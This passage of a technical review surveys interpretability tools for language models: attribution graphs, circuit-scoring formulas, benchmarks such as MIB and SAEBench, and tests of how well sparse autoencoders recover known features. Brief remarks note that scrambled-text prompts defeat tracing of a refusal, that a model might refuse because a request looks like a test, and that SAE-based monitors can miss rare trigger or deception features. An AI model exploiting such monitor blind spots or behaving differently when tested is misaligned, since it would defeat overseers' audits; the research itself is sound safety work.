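Error nodes are one reason a trace can fail. Nothing in the graph explains where an error node comes from, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In one test, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing malware when the request was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Failing on unusual text is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who attack models often write unusual prompts.

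Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. In smaller models, the known explanation is that an attention head finds what followed the previous "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to the option marked B but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

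A graph normally shows only active latents, but an inactive one can matter just as much. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about someone it doesn't know, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" latents stayed inactive. Researchers found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

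The cross-layer design may hide interactions between latents. On an analogy between capitals and countries, ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a path of seven steps made entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version combined them into latents in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, and the simpler graph left this out. If the model really works that way, the simpler graph is less accurate.

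### Tools since the first graphs

After Anthropic released its tracing library in May 2025, anyone could make a graph for a small open model. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 graphs within weeks. The same update improved the labels on many nodes. Neuronpedia's older method relied mainly on the token where a latent fired most, and labelled one latent "citation numbers". The new method also used the tokens that came next, which were all the number 8, and labelled the latent "say 8".

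By August 2025, users could test a hypothesis within the graph. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) repeated the Dallas example this way. Suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", suppressing "Texas" made it answer "Albany", and adding a California latent made it answer "Sacramento". Lin calls this strong evidence for the circuit but not proof. The update also announced open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and a comparison of eleven transcoder designs by several organisations.

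Training such a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a 2-million-latent version on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for a 5-million-latent version on the 9B model. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced graphs with attention units for Qwen3 1.7B, which are a step towards filling the largest gap, though on a model far smaller than Claude.

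### Scoring a circuit

A convincing diagram may leave out half of what produces a behaviour, so researchers also score circuits with numbers. Take the prompt "The parents", after which the next word should be "are" and not "is". The usual measure $m$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words. Researchers measure it for the full model $M$, for the model with everything ablated ($\varnothing$), with only the circuit $C$ intact, and with only the circuit ablated ($\bar{C}$). Arora and colleagues define two scores from these measurements, each averaged over many prompts:

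$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model has a score difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit alone gives 3.7, and the model without the circuit gives 0.9:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{3.7 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.91 \qquad \mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.11$$

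The best values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. This circuit reproduces 91 percent of the behaviour, and the rest of the model produces 11 percent without it.

The second score detects the backup problem. If the model still had a difference of 3.5 without the circuit, completeness would be 0.86, and either the circuit or the rest of the model would be enough to produce the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness score" for a different measure, the share of a graph's important inputs that come from latents instead of error nodes, where higher is better.

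Both scores apply only to the prompts and ablation method used to compute them. A circuit that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" in simple sentences may fail on longer ones, and a circuit that scores well under mean ablation may score worse under patching.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues used these scores to show that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of SAE latents. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence, including harder ones like "The secretaries near the cars", in which the nearest noun is not the subject. They chose units using 300 pairs of sentences for each kind and tested them on 40 new pairs.

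A method called RelP ranked the neurons. It freezes the nonlinear steps, much as Anthropic's method does, and estimates every neuron's effect on the output in one backward pass. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. However, RelP also freezes attention, so it can't be used to explain why the model attends to one position rather than another.

The circuit was far less compact when described by its connections than by its neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. That is too many for anyone to read, whereas a person could read 200 neuron descriptions in an afternoon.

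They then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, naming a capital and saying "Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

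A different model with different units gave very similar results, which is encouraging. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and they left out 234 of the 257 neurons when drawing the circuit. Their result for a single neuron depends less on this choice. Across 50 questions about state capitals, turning one neuron up or down could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

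Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built an automated pipeline that groups and describes the neurons.

### How SAEs ranked on a common benchmark

Most papers test a new method on tasks their authors chose, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to give every method the same models, prompts and pairs for patching. Researchers can submit their own methods, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

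The first part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. A method's score is the average distance between these faithfulness values and 1, so lower is better. Random circuits scored about 0.7. On the task with Mary and John, the best methods scored 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, so they were clearly finding connections that matter for the task.

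The best methods estimated the effects of patching from gradients, which is much faster than patching each connection separately. Surprisingly, exact patching was sometimes far worse. On the same task with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49, while the best gradient-based method scored 0.01 (lower is better). The team used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes more compute, and this may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, and removing several together can have a quite different effect.

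SAEs appear in the second part, which tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. The researcher patches the variable from one prompt into another and checks whether the model gives the predicted answer. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over its layers.

| Variable | Trained directions | Plain activation values | SAE latents | Whole activation |
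|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Continent of a city | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Carried one in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

The trained directions come from distributed alignment search, which has an obvious advantage over an SAE because it learns directions using the variable the researcher wants to find. The comparison between SAE latents and plain activation values is fairer because the team trained a filter to select the most useful units of each, and the SAE latents still did worse. Mueller and colleagues call these plain values "neurons", but they are the individual numbers in an activation, not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied.

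The team used public SAEs and didn't search thoroughly for the best settings, so better dictionaries might close some of the gap. The result also concerns variables chosen in advance. SAEs may still help researchers who don't know what to look for, and Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders in this way.

No method found the carried one reliably. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were no better than chance. The models may represent it in a form that these methods can't detect, or they may not carry at all. The separate paths for size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku are one way to add without carrying, though Llama and Gemma may use a different method.

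Researchers competed on the benchmark later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did removing components whose effects were unstable. Methods that could learn nonlinear representations were substantially better at finding variables. This may mean some variables are not simple directions, but a more flexible method can also fit a variable that the model doesn't use, so its successes need more checking.

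### Several circuits can pass the same tests

More than one circuit can produce the same behaviour, although researchers usually talk about finding "the" circuit. Méloux and colleagues showed this in a network small enough for them to check every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own, and an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates.

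They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. The team tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly under patching, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

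Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative circuits than these toy networks suggest. The team could not test this directly, but they did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

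Their circuit test was close to a test of faithfulness, since it required only that the circuit work on its own. Testing for completeness would rule out some of the alternatives. If either of two circuits can do the task, removing one leaves the other working, so each scores poorly on completeness and only the two combined score well. But completeness doesn't settle what the neurons in a circuit mean, and preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

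Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. That is reasonable when all the candidate explanations predict the same behaviour. But suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model refused a request because it was harmful or because it looked like a test. These two explanations imply different behaviour once the model is deployed. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to find a prompt on which they predict different answers, such as a harmful request that doesn't look like a test.

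## Testing the tools where the true features are known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a model such as Llama, so researchers have built test cases where the features are known. Some generate artificial activations from features they chose. Others use small networks that have a known design or are trained on a simple task, such as predicting chess moves.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call the property tested here recoverability. They distinguish it from whether people can describe a latent, whether the model computes with it, and whether it is useful for a task, since a latent can meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

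### Activations made from known features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment in which the true features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. To make an artificial activation, they switched each feature on with a probability of 0.00625, so about 20 were active at a time. They gave the active features random strengths around 1 and added them up. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so each SAE had the right size and sparsity, both of which researchers would have to guess for a real model.

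To score recovery, they compared each true direction $f_i$ with every latent direction $d_j$ and kept the highest cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

A score of 1 means that at least one latent points exactly along the feature. Low scores are very little evidence of a match, because with this many random directions in 100 dimensions, even two unrelated true features can easily have a similarity of 0.35.

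The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs captured about 67 percent of the variance, close to what Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. The team attributes TopK's success to its fixed number of latents per input, which makes training less likely to find another combination that also fits.

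They then made the feature frequencies more realistic, with the most common features appearing in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAEs captured 71 percent of the variance, slightly more than before, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Training minimises the average error, and a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations hardly affects it. SAEs are therefore likely to miss features for a rare trigger phrase or an unusual form of deception.

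### Why scores differ so much between tests

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, got different results on their own synthetic data, the Linear Representation Bench. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and each feature is absent 99 percent of the time. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which had failed in the first test, recovered about 85 percent of the features at a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95. TopK did about as well. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, with average best similarities of only 0.21 and 0.24.

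Part of the difference may come from how crowded the space is. Compressed sensing is the theory of how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses a standard result from this theory, that identifying which $K$ of $N$ possible features are active requires roughly $K \log(N/K)$ dimensions. The table applies this rule to three synthetic tests, including SynthSAEBench, described below.

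| Test | True features | Active on average | Dimensions needed | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 100 |
| Linear Representation Bench | 1,000 | 10 | 46 | 768 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 |

The rule omits a constant factor, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful. The first test is by far the hardest by this measure, but it was still solvable, since TopK found nearly every feature when all were equally common. The scores also measure slightly different things. Korznikov and colleagues compared the directions that latents add to the reconstruction, while Tang and colleagues compared the patterns that switch latents on.

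TopK's success may also depend on choosing the right L0. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic test, with 128 features, in which raising $k$ from 20 to 50 cut TopK's recovery from 98.4 to 23.4 percent. This suggests that setting L0 too high can also sharply reduce recovery, although setting it too low is usually the worse mistake.

### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Real features rarely occur independently. A text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, and is probably more likely than most texts to mention vets. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, builds such relationships into its 16,384 features. Most belong to 128 trees, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and children of the same parent never occur together. Other features tend to occur together without being related in a tree. Each feature occurs in between 0.05 and 40 percent of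 activations.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents. This is deliberate, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features. The benchmark reports explained variance and three scores for the latents themselves:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, and averages over the pairs. Two features can't claim the same latent, as they could in the earlier recovery score.
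- Uniqueness finds the closest feature to each latent and counts how many different features appear. If four latents are closest to "dog", "dog", "cat" and "horse", uniqueness is 3/4.
- F1 treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature.

Even the Matryoshka SAEs' F1 of about 0.88 overstates how well the dictionary as a whole performs, because F1 is averaged over latents and measures only how well they detect the features they have found. A dictionary with 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the features one to one, and the missing features do not lower the score.

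Raising L0 made latents detect more occurrences of their features but also fire more often when those features were absent. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, which fits the idea that SAEs reconstruct activations more efficiently by merging features that occur together. When feature strengths varied more, the latents' directions moved closer to the true ones, but F1 fell because weak activations became hard to distinguish from the overlap between other features.

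Because the true features are known, researchers can also build a perfect SAE by hand and test whether an evaluation method recognises it, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire on it

A latent's encoder pattern determines when it fires, and this pattern may not match the latent's decoder direction. Most recovery scores measure only the decoder direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested both on a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network learned to represent 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10.

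Bal trained TopK SAEs on the compressed activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, requiring at least 0.9 for a match. For the ablation test, Bal presented one feature alone, set its matched latent to zero and measured the change in the network's output. For the steering test, Bal left the feature out and forced the latent on.

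An SAE with $k = 4$ matched all 22 features, but two of the matched latents never fired on their feature in 500 samples, even though their similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. Ablating them had no effect because they were already at zero. A deliberately poor SAE with $k = 13$ matched 18 features, and three of the matched latents never fired.

The network's geometry explains all five cases. The network saved space by storing features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for the line they share. The latent fired whenever feature 1 was present. Feature 8 pushed the latent's input below zero, and the encoder turns negative values into zero, so the latent did not fire. Steering still worked because a researcher can set the latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces. This raised feature 8's output about 310 times as much as it changed the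 average of the other features. A monitor built on this latent would miss feature 8 every time, even though steering with the latent controls feature 8 very precisely.

Much of this problem comes from ignoring the sign of the match. Korznikov and colleagues kept the sign, so their score would not have counted feature 8 as recovered by this latent. SynthSAEBench's MCC ignores it. Bal's abstract also gives a higher figure, that up to 77 percent of matched features have silent latents. That figure comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE and covers all 22 of its closest pairs. Bal identifies only one of the 17 silent latents as passing the 0.9 threshold. The later run, with 2 of 22 and 3 of 18, is a better guide.

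A latent can also stay silent because TopK keeps only a limited number of the largest activations, and those of other latents are consistently larger. In the poor SAE, one such latent was so close to the cutoff that it counted as a fourth silent match on Windows but not on Linux, where the software rounded numbers slightly differently.

Bal then tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and eight positive prompts for each. The true directions were not available, so Bal estimated them from the difference between average activations on prompts with and without the concept, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven latents never fired, but seven matches are far too few to estimate how often this happens. More strangely, one latent was the closest latent for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Either that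 latent is not specific to anything, or the estimated directions share an irrelevant component.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an even worse result from a toy model with 500 features in 64 dimensions, of which only 50 affected the output. The SAEs recovered none of those 50 in any of 24 runs, even when a similarity of just 0.3 counted as a match. This is suspicious because a few hundred random directions in 64 dimensions would usually include one that close to any given feature, so the scoring method may be partly responsible.

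### When recovery is guaranteed

Mathematicians studied this problem long before anyone applied it to language models. It is hard because different combinations of features can add up to the same activation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Feature A has one dimension to itself, while B and C point in opposite directions along the other. If A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, B and C mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE outputs 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and zero for C, so A looks like the strongest feature when it is the weakest. More training can't fix this, because the activation would be the same if B were 0.2 and C were absent.

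The same paper proves that an SAE recovers the true features, and only those, under two conditions. The features must be so sparse that two are almost never active at once, and no two may have a positive cosine similarity. The second condition limits a space with $d$ dimensions to at most $2d$ features, or 8,192 in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. Real models do not meet this condition if superposition is as heavy as most SAE researchers assume.

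According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, older results require only that feature directions be nearly at right angles to each other. The survey also describes a way to enforce this by fine-tuning the language model around a fixed SAE whose directions barely overlap. Each activation then has one correct description, but that description applies to the fine-tuned model, and an auditor usually wants to know about the original.

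Tang and colleagues prove that an SAE can have essentially zero reconstruction error without recovering a single true feature, even when every feature is a linear direction. Training can also get stuck before the error reaches zero. In their simplest example, the SAE has two latents for two features at right angles. One latent fires for both features and points halfway between them, while the other is dead. Slightly changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't help. This gives a reason to restart dead latents during training, which is already common practice.

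Tang and colleagues suggest fixing some latents to known features. Doing so raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9 to 87.6 percent. On real data, they had to substitute the average activations of labelled classes for the known features.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that provably finds every feature if the data follow an assumed statistical model. The method adjusts each latent's offset during training so that the latent fires at close to a target frequency. A practical version assigns different targets to different groups of latents. In the synthetic test that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, this version recovered 100 percent of the features when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9 percent when they did not. The guarantee depends on facts that nobody knows about a language model.

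The standard encoder makes one linear calculation and then applies a simple nonlinear step. O'Neill and colleagues prove that it cannot always identify the right features, even when the dictionary is correct and the activation contains enough information, according to compressed sensing theory, to recover them. A slower search can do better, but a better search does not necessarily lead to a better dictionary. Matching pursuit, for example, learned poor latents on SynthSAEBench.

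Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that in any dictionary that minimises the usual L1 loss, no latent can fire only when another latent is active, whatever the data. Suppose a model has a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, and another for digits within base64. An optimal dictionary can't have a latent for each, since the second would fire only when the first did. A user who finds separate latents for digits and letters in base64, but none for base64 in general, therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the general concept, because minimising the loss would have removed the general latent even if the model had the concept.

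Researchers can also use these conditions to check an SAE without knowing the true features. Dorrell found that real SAEs met the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them as the test data became less similar to it. This is a reason to distrust a dictionary trained on web pages when an auditor applies it to, say, a coding agent's transcripts.

### Networks built to a known design

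Artificial activations do not come from a network that computes anything. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which steps the network carries out. They can also compress the network, which then drops features it doesn't need and stores the less important ones in superposition.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four of these networks, which reversed a list, sorted it in two different ways, or counted how often a token had appeared. An SAE-based method perfectly identified which parts of the attention heads performed these tasks. However, the lists had at most six tokens, and the test checked only whether the method found the right attention components, not whether individual latents matched the program's variables.

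*InterpBench* (2024) has a similar limitation. It contains 86 small transformers, each trained to follow a known circuit, and most are based on Tracr programs. Training makes them more like ordinary networks than compiled transformers are. However, the known circuits are specified as attention heads and MLP layers, so researchers can use them to score a circuit-finding method but not a dictionary of latents.

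Board games come closer to a test of the latents. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers trained to predict moves from written records of chess and Othello games. The records list only moves, but earlier work had shown that such models also represent the state of the board. The team could therefore compute properties such as "there is a knight on f3" for every position and look for them in the SAE. Chess has 768 such properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

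They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and used two scores. Coverage takes the best single latent for each property, measures its F1 and averages the results. Board reconstruction uses every latent that is at least 95 percent precise for some property, and checks how much of the board these latents reveal together. The best results were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
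|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly found something the models had learned, since SAEs trained on the model with random weights scored very badly. The gap between the two scores is more informative, because it shows that the latents together could reconstruct most of the board even though the best single latent for a property was usually a mediocre detector. One latent might fire for a knight on f3 only in a common opening, and others might fire for a knight there in different positions. An auditor who searches for a single "knight on f3" latent and checks how often it fires would therefore underestimate what the model has learned.

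SAEs with 8,192 latents beat those with 4,096 on both new scores, coverage and reconstruction. The two sizes looked equally good by the usual measures, which are L0 and the effect on the model's predictions.

The researchers still chose the list of properties themselves. The high probe scores show that the activations contain the position of each piece, but the model may divide up the board differently. For example, the researchers found that latents tended to represent "my king" rather than "the white king", so they used only activations from just before White's move. A low coverage score can therefore mean either that the SAE failed or that the researchers looked for the wrong properties.

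### Whether the results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, and the benchmark makes this true by construction. They argue that an SAE that fails even there is unlikely to work on a language model.

This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails every such test, but a failure on one test may come from how its data were made. BatchTopK, for example, recovered almost nothing in one synthetic test and 85 percent of the features in another. Korznikov and colleagues also used random directions, whereas a trained network can arrange its features to reduce interference, as Bal's network did with its opposite pairs, so real features could be easier to recover.

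Good results on synthetic data are even harder to transfer to real models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an SAE still produces a reconstruction when its assumptions are false, so the user can't tell from the output that anything is wrong. Researchers also disagree about what some real representations are. For example, activations that form a circle might be a single two-dimensional feature, or several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. With synthetic data, the designer chooses the answer in advance. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap, so the benchmark's settings for all of these are guesses.

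Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark reproduces three patterns already seen in language models: Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction, probes beat SAEs, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. This agreement is the best evidence that the benchmark resembles real activations in ways that matter. It does not extend to synthetic tests in general, since BatchTopK recovered 85 percent of the features on the Linear Representation Bench and JumpReLU recovered none. Language models with deliberately planted behaviours avoid the problem of artificial data, but their makers know only what they planted, not the model's other features.

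## Comparing trained tools with random controls, and checking the benchmarks

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but researchers can compare a tool with a version that had little chance to learn. They set part of the tool to random values, leave the rest alone and repeat the test. This control is like the placebo in a drug trial. If 60 percent of patients recover on the drug and 58 percent recover on sugar pills, the 60 percent is very weak evidence that the drug works. Likewise, if an SAE with random parts scores nearly as well as a trained one, the trained one's high score is not evidence that it found the model's features.

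### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on real activations after their synthetic experiment. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained three controls on the same text with the same settings:

- The frozen decoder keeps each latent's direction at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
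- The frozen encoder keeps the patterns that switch latents on at their random starting values. Training sets only the firing thresholds and the directions.

In the paper's main comparison, the controls scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained SAEs scored 0.90. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent can classify text by a known concept such as a profession or a language, the controls scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On causal editing, the controls scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the latent values for one name with those for another. For example, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the city's language. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts unchanged.

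The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different controls. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing is right half the time. Across all the models and layers, with three runs of each SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. The paper's claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong,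 but the advantage of training is often surprisingly small.

The editing results from the other two layers are weak evidence either way. Every SAE at those layers, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but never change the intended one.

Random firing patterns still reached 0.64 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. In 2,304 dimensions, a typical random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the direction for any given concept, but the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.09. Choosing the best latent for each concept can therefore find a weak but real detector in a random set.

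The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random of the controls. Its encoder trains freely, and the 0.8 limit lets each decoder direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a true feature can turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6. The team calculates that the chance of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, so the control almost certainly can't learn exact features, but it can learn directions that are partly aligned with them. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the directions entirely lowered it to about 0.55, so even small movements seem to help.

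The team chose this control because one ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after only 5 percent of training, when most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Its final explained variance was 0.86. Much of an SAE's reconstruction score may therefore come from combining nearly random directions well.

Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general, which seems right. The result does not show that trained SAEs learn nothing. It also does not settle whether any particular latent is a true feature, because all these scores are averages.

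For a more extreme control in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin randomised the encoder and decoder of a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B and adjusted the firing threshold to keep the same L0. The random SAE scored lower than the original on all six benchmarks, including 0.74 against 0.86 on sparse probing and 0.69 against 0.79 on interpretability. The benchmarks can therefore detect a complete lack of learning. But 0.74 looks respectable on its own, and a user might not guess that it came from a random SAE.

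Chanin also shuffled the decoder, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. The scores for interpretability and for two versions of sparse probing hardly changed, because those tests don't use the decoder directions. Steering with this SAE would have the wrong effect for almost every latent, and nobody could detect the problem from these three scores.

### SAEs on models that never learned anything

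Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models had their trained weights, while others had either their weights from before training or random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the team scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, which tests whether a label describes the marked tokens.

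In the smallest models, latents from random networks scored worse than those from trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the scores overlapped. A random network still gives each word a consistent activation, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. For example, one latent in a randomised model fired on "tasks", which made it very easy to label. When the team gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, no word had a consistent activation, and the scores fell to roughly chance.

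In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models mostly still fired on only one or a few. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only the trained version had latents that both fired on many different tokens and had accurate labels. A user can check how varied a latent's tokens are by counting the distinct ones in its top examples. A good label on a latent that fires only on "tasks" may reflect only the spelling of the input.

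Randomising the model made a far bigger difference for the board-game SAEs. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already comes in rare, meaningful units that a random network can pass along, whereas the useful concepts in a chess game need not be rare.

The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title attributes the problem to the metrics, a claim that is easier to defend. Korznikov and colleagues cite the study as evidence that SAEs find spurious features in models with no learned structure. But a random network still computes something, even if it only preserves the structure of its input, and Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE might be describing that simple computation correctly. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

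### What SAEBench measures

Many of these scores come from *SAEBench*, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. The release includes more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and Neuronpedia hosts the results. The times below are for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. They exclude about two and a half hours of setup that a user can reuse for other SAEs.

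| Measure | What it tests | Minutes per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation | 9 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a latent's label predicts which passages make it fire | 9 |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a known concept | 3 |
| Absorption | How much first-letter information has moved out of the main latents for that letter | 26 |
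| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about a city or person and leave others alone | 45 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue | 6 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one category's latents harms only that category's classifier | 2 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and spares the rest | 10 |

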